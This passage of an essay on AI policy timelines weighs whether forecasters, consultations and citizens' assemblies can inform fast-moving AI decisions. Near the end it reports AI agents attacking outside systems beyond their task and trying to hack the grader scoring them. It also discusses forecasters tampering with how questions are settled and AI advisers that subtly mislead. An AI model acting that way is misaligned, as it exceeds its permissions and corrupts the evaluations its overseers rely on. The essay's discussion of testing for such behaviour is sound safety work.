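Most of those months pass between meetings. Ireland's assembly needed about ten days of meetings to consider abortion, but spread them over five months. If a government paid members to meet every weekday, they could finish in two weeks. People with demanding jobs or small children might then refuse to take part, and members would have less time to read or ask for more evidence. Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements took one day, but its question was much narrower.

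Adoption is slower than any of this. When Ciocca and colleagues asked US officials about it in 2022, they used a time frame of five to ten years.

### Recent decisions about AI

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations. On 9 June it released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on voluntary safety standards and independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December the task force and six companies agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by 31 December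 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

The European Union has moved more slowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The postponement became law in July 2026, and the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

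On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks.

| Decision | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model of Mythos's class for general use | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | About 2 months |
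| Which auditors the accord's signatories should hire | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
| What minimum standards they should adopt | 29 September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 4 months |
| Whether to postpone the EU's high-risk duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| Whether Anthropic is ready to train its next model | November 2026 | January 2027 | At least 6 weeks |

An existing team of human forecasters could have answered questions about any of these decisions. An online consultation could have finished before the June release if the organisers had started at once with a platform already in place. An assembly as long as France's would have finished too late for all five decisions. One as long as Ireland's could perhaps have advised on the EU's postponement, but only if the organisers had begun recruiting members as soon as the Commission made its proposal.

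Outsiders had less time than the table suggests. Anthropic must have known before April what Mythos could do, and Amodei announced the training delay only after it had begun. The accord's signatories knew in September that they would need auditors, but when they agreed on the dates, they had 28 days left to hire them and 59 days to adopt standards.

Some decisions take even less time. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Parekh also writes that Amodei published an essay on a Saturday in September asking the industry to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Nobody could have consulted the public in a day, though agreeing in principle committed the companies to very little.

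The EU's postponement of its duties gives governments more time. From July 2026, they have 16 months until the first starting date and 24 until the second. That is long enough to hold an assembly on how strictly to enforce the duties and to publish a reply, though the assembly's members could not easily change the duties.

Governments can also set regular times to seek advice. In August the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating new models, based on an order asking companies to share previews with the government before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials could ask for forecasts of misuse each time they receive a preview. They would need to prepare the questions in advance, because a company ready to release a model will not want to wait while officials agree on definitions.

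### What a six-week delay buys

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He says that no safety incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

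Anthropic has postponed one pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, but its other research continues. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

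Two to three days would not be enough for a human forecasting team to answer even one question. But the delay allows six more weeks for one decision, whether to start the run in January. Anthropic could use that time to ask outside forecasters how likely its security is to withstand an attempt to steal the model. The extra time barely helps anyone hoping to build a trusted institution before dangerous systems exist.

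Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model, during which it could not use the model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that such a rule would have a larger effect, because it would apply to each new model in turn:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
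|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. The paper uses the same model as the other columns, so it does not independently confirm them. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

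These projections have wide uncertainty, and Lifland made the generous assumptions that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, 126 days would be long enough for a consultation or a short assembly, though not for the American intelligence agencies to change how they write reports.

### Multiplying the chances

A simple model shows how much speed matters compared with accuracy and willingness to listen. It multiplies three probabilities:

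effect = P(the tool answers the question well) × P(the answer comes in time) × P(the answer changes the decision).

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the last one is the chance that a good, timely answer changes what somebody does. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| Case | Good answer | In time | Changes the decision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
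| Better tool | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Always in time | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| More willing decision-makers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

With the starting values, the tool improves three decisions in a hundred. Removing all time pressure raises that to six, while tripling willingness to listen raises it to nine. If willingness stayed at 0.1, a tool that was always right and on time would still change only one decision in ten. The records of forecasting in governments and of citizens' assemblies suggest that willingness is often low, so it probably has the most room to rise.

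However, the three factors affect each other. For example, people may listen more to a forecaster with a better record. If raising the first probability to 0.9 also raised the last, willingness, from 0.1 to 0.2, the product would be 0.09, the same as if willingness alone had tripled. More time might also improve the answer, since forecasters could do more research.

The model also leaves out the harm from bad answers. Suppose decision-makers can't tell good answers from bad ones, and a bad answer does as much harm as a good one does good. At the starting point, the tool improves 3% of decisions and worsens 2% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1), a net gain of 1 percentage point. If willingness triples, it improves 9% and worsens 6%, a net gain of 3 points. If accuracy rises to 0.9 instead, it improves 4.5% and worsens 0.5%, a net gain of 4 points, so raising accuracy now helps more than tripling willingness.

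If each bad answer did more than one and a half times as much harm as a good one does good, the original tool would do more harm than good, and getting people to rely on it more would increase that harm. Persuading officials to trust these tools is therefore a good first priority only if the tools are already reliable on the questions officials ask, or if officials can recognise the bad answers.

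The product also doesn't account for how important each decision is. A 3% chance of improving a treaty on AI could be worth more than a 30% chance of improving a county's rules for chatbots.

### The case for building early

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that AI could make forecasting and other ways of finding the truth much cheaper, and that early work on such tools could have lasting effects. It estimates that the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, because hardly anyone in power wants a takeover.

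One argument for starting early is that an impressive demonstration now could persuade the leading AI companies to keep working on making their models good forecasters and strategic advisers, and to share those abilities with other institutions. The companies are still deciding, and they might instead use their models almost entirely for technical research.

Another argument for starting early is that people accept a new method more readily before they know it will contradict them. A government could agree today to publish independent forecasts of the effects of any future AI law, while ministers still expect the forecasts to support them. Getting their agreement would be much harder after forecasters had predicted that their own bill would fail. AI forecasters that start early will also have longer track records when somebody has to decide whether to trust them.

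The author thinks human forecasting never caught on because, although useful, it doesn't give outsiders enough of an advantage to outcompete experienced professionals, who are slow to change their habits. Organisations may adopt AI forecasters more readily. People are already used to scoring AI systems numerically, and once AI has many other advantages over human experts, organisations will have strong reasons to switch.

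In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) argues that small speed-ups can matter a great deal. If tools for verifying agreements arrived a few months sooner, companies or governments might settle critical safety commitments before anyone built dangerous systems. Qureshi adds that useful products often arrive long after they become possible. Researchers had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines did not come out until late 2020.

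The Covid-19 vaccines support the case for preparation, but they also show how much urgent demand can speed up development. Companies developed them within about a year of the outbreak because the technology was ready and governments badly wanted them. A serious AI accident might create the same demand for good forecasts, but a forecasting tool that nobody had tested beforehand would be much less ready than mRNA technology was in 2020.

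Qureshi also considers the objection that companies will build these tools anyway. That seems likely for financial forecasting, where accuracy earns money. Forecasting the effects of a treaty or helping people reason about ethics is much less profitable, so donors and governments could make more difference there.

The Forethought essay concedes that much of this work may soon become obsolete as general models improve or larger companies do it better. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, which suggests roughly how long a lead might last. A nine-month lead is valuable if a major decision falls within it, and one probably would if AI decisions keep coming as often as they did in 2026.

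The essay's advice about governments is less convincing. It suggests improving the tools elsewhere and offering them to governments later, because its author expects governments to be difficult to work with. But officials' habits change more slowly than software, so leaving governments until last would postpone the slowest part of the work. The author held this view only weakly, and the tools were much worse in 2024.

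### Would anyone listen?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that AI forecasters will greatly improve what the public believes or what politicians do. Many governments already pursue policies that hardly any honest expert supports, and he asks why one more opposing expert should make a difference just because it is an AI. He also sees intelligent, technically skilled people post claims on Twitter that they could quickly disprove by asking a chatbot, sometimes one they are helping to build.

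If Alexander is right, delaying AI would not help much by itself. People who ignore a forecast available in five minutes are not short of time, so they would still ignore it if they had six more weeks.

Alexander's own behaviour illustrates the problem. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. His movement had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope. He decided that the question was probably unlike those the systems were good at, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged him.

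He had reasonable grounds. AI experts have often forecast AI progress better than superforecasters, and nobody has much evidence about how well AI systems forecast on unprecedented treaties. But almost any official could say something similar about an unwelcome forecast, since most important decisions are unusual in some way. To separate good reasons from excuses, officials would have to say beforehand which kinds of question they would trust a system to answer.

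Alexander's hopeful scenario would take years. He thinks experts' bad mistakes in the late 2010s and early 2020s reduced trust in expertise, so several very good calls by AI in the late 2020s and early 2030s might gradually restore some of it. This could well happen, but too late for any major decision made in 2027.

Some groups are more willing than others, however. Alexander writes mostly about public opinion and elected politicians, but a company's security team may want the most accurate answer it can get, as the Czech ministries did when they had to house refugees. Practical decisions made by small groups may be the best place to try AI forecasts, even if public arguments about AI stay as confused as Alexander expects.

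### What to do with extra time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that when people proposed a pause in 2023, nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of that year's models to studying human psychology with bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, because researchers could learn so much from current models. The delay would also give society more time for public deliberation.

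In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that the world may need the option to "buy time" and lacks the means to do so. It does not call for an immediate slowdown.

Critics of Amodei think he proposes too little. Gould and Bostock argue that his current plans would not gain the extra year or two he wants. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. If superintelligence were six generations of models away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days.

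Lifland and colleagues think it would take many years to make the risk very small. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Their group's July proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026)). That delay would give governments enough time to adopt forecasting, and some ten-year questions would resolve.

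The main argument against a delay that long is that it might be impossible or make things worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and because people would lose its benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so a delay of several years could lead to many deaths. He also puts the United States' lead at 12 months at most, so the country would lose it by waiting an extra two years alone. Lifland, by contrast, concludes from the short lead that the two countries have to slow down together.

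Qureshi points out that slowing AI requires the agreement of officials or companies and threatens somebody's profits, while anyone can start building better tools without permission. People can also do both. But if Alexander's doubts are justified, the builders will still need officials to agree before their tools have any effect.

Extra time would help forecasting and deliberation most if people used it for work they cannot do in a crisis, such as testing. Researchers cannot resolve a question about 2028 any sooner, but they could run the quicker experiments that are still missing, such as a randomised trial of whether forecasts change officials' decisions.

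A standing mandate would save time later. If a parliament passed a rule like East Belgium's, each new assembly would already know which committee must reply and by when. The organisers could also keep a list of people who had agreed to serve and call a panel within days. The list would need frequent renewal, because people move and lose interest, and those who stay on it may become less like the general public.

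Trust between political opponents takes longer to build. The Forethought essay suggests a non-partisan government agency that would either use AI to inform decisions or check that other agencies used it honestly. It also proposes that institutions with different political affiliations verify claims about AI systems, so that most people would trust at least one competent checker. For instance, Republicans and Democrats could each pick a team to test the same AI forecaster. If both teams found it accurate, neither party could easily call it biased.

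All this work has to begin before anyone knows how much time there will be. Governments would also have to decide whether to slow AI development to gain a year or more before they have the mature tools that the extra time is supposed to provide. They can still get cheap AI forecasts and ask people what level of risk they would accept. If they wait for better advice before deciding, a slowdown may no longer be possible by the time they get it.

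### Faster AI, shorter windows

Advances in AI make the tools faster but also leave less time to use them. Qureshi describes a future in which AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, so that people have months to make decisions that would once have taken years. At ten times the usual pace, as much would change during a nine-month assembly as used to change in seven and a half years. Its members could start by discussing one technology and finish after several newer ones had replaced it.

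Speeding up only part of the process may not be enough. With an AI forecaster, the ministry could cut its consultation from seven weeks to four, but it would still be too late if the time allowed for the decision had fallen from eight weeks to three. It would have to shorten its meetings too, perhaps by agreeing in advance on the questions it would ask about any new model.

Hurried decision-makers are also more exposed to bad advice, because they have less time to check it. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Similar tampering could also arise in forecasting, where organisers increasingly use AI to settle questions as well as to answer them. They should make sure that a forecaster cannot improve its score by tampering with the system that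 settles the questions.

A subtler problem is an AI system that is honest about most subjects but misleading about a few. A good average Brier score would not reveal a bias that affected only forecasts about the system's developer. The Forethought essay suggests asking pairs of questions that differ only in their political or commercial implications, and checking whether the system becomes more evasive or relies on different sources. Forethought has since proposed a standard set of tests for bias, flattery and manipulation, so that buyers could choose systems that pass them.

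The essay also describes a tougher test. One team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible about events up to a year away, and researchers would see whether people who used its advice to make forecasts noticed. If those people ended up believing terrible forecasts, the essay says, one should assume that an AI system with its own aims could also mislead people about more distant events, whose outcomes nobody can check for years.

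Even accurate tools could be dangerous if only a few people had them. Qureshi warns that a group with much better forecasts or negotiating tools could gain an unfair advantage and, in an extreme case, might use it to seize power. She expects better understanding to prevent more harm than it causes, since most disasters come from mistakes and failures to cooperate, but she wants the tools to be widely available. A regulator with the same forecaster as the companies it oversees could ask it the same questions, but would not know what the companies had learned from their unreleased models.
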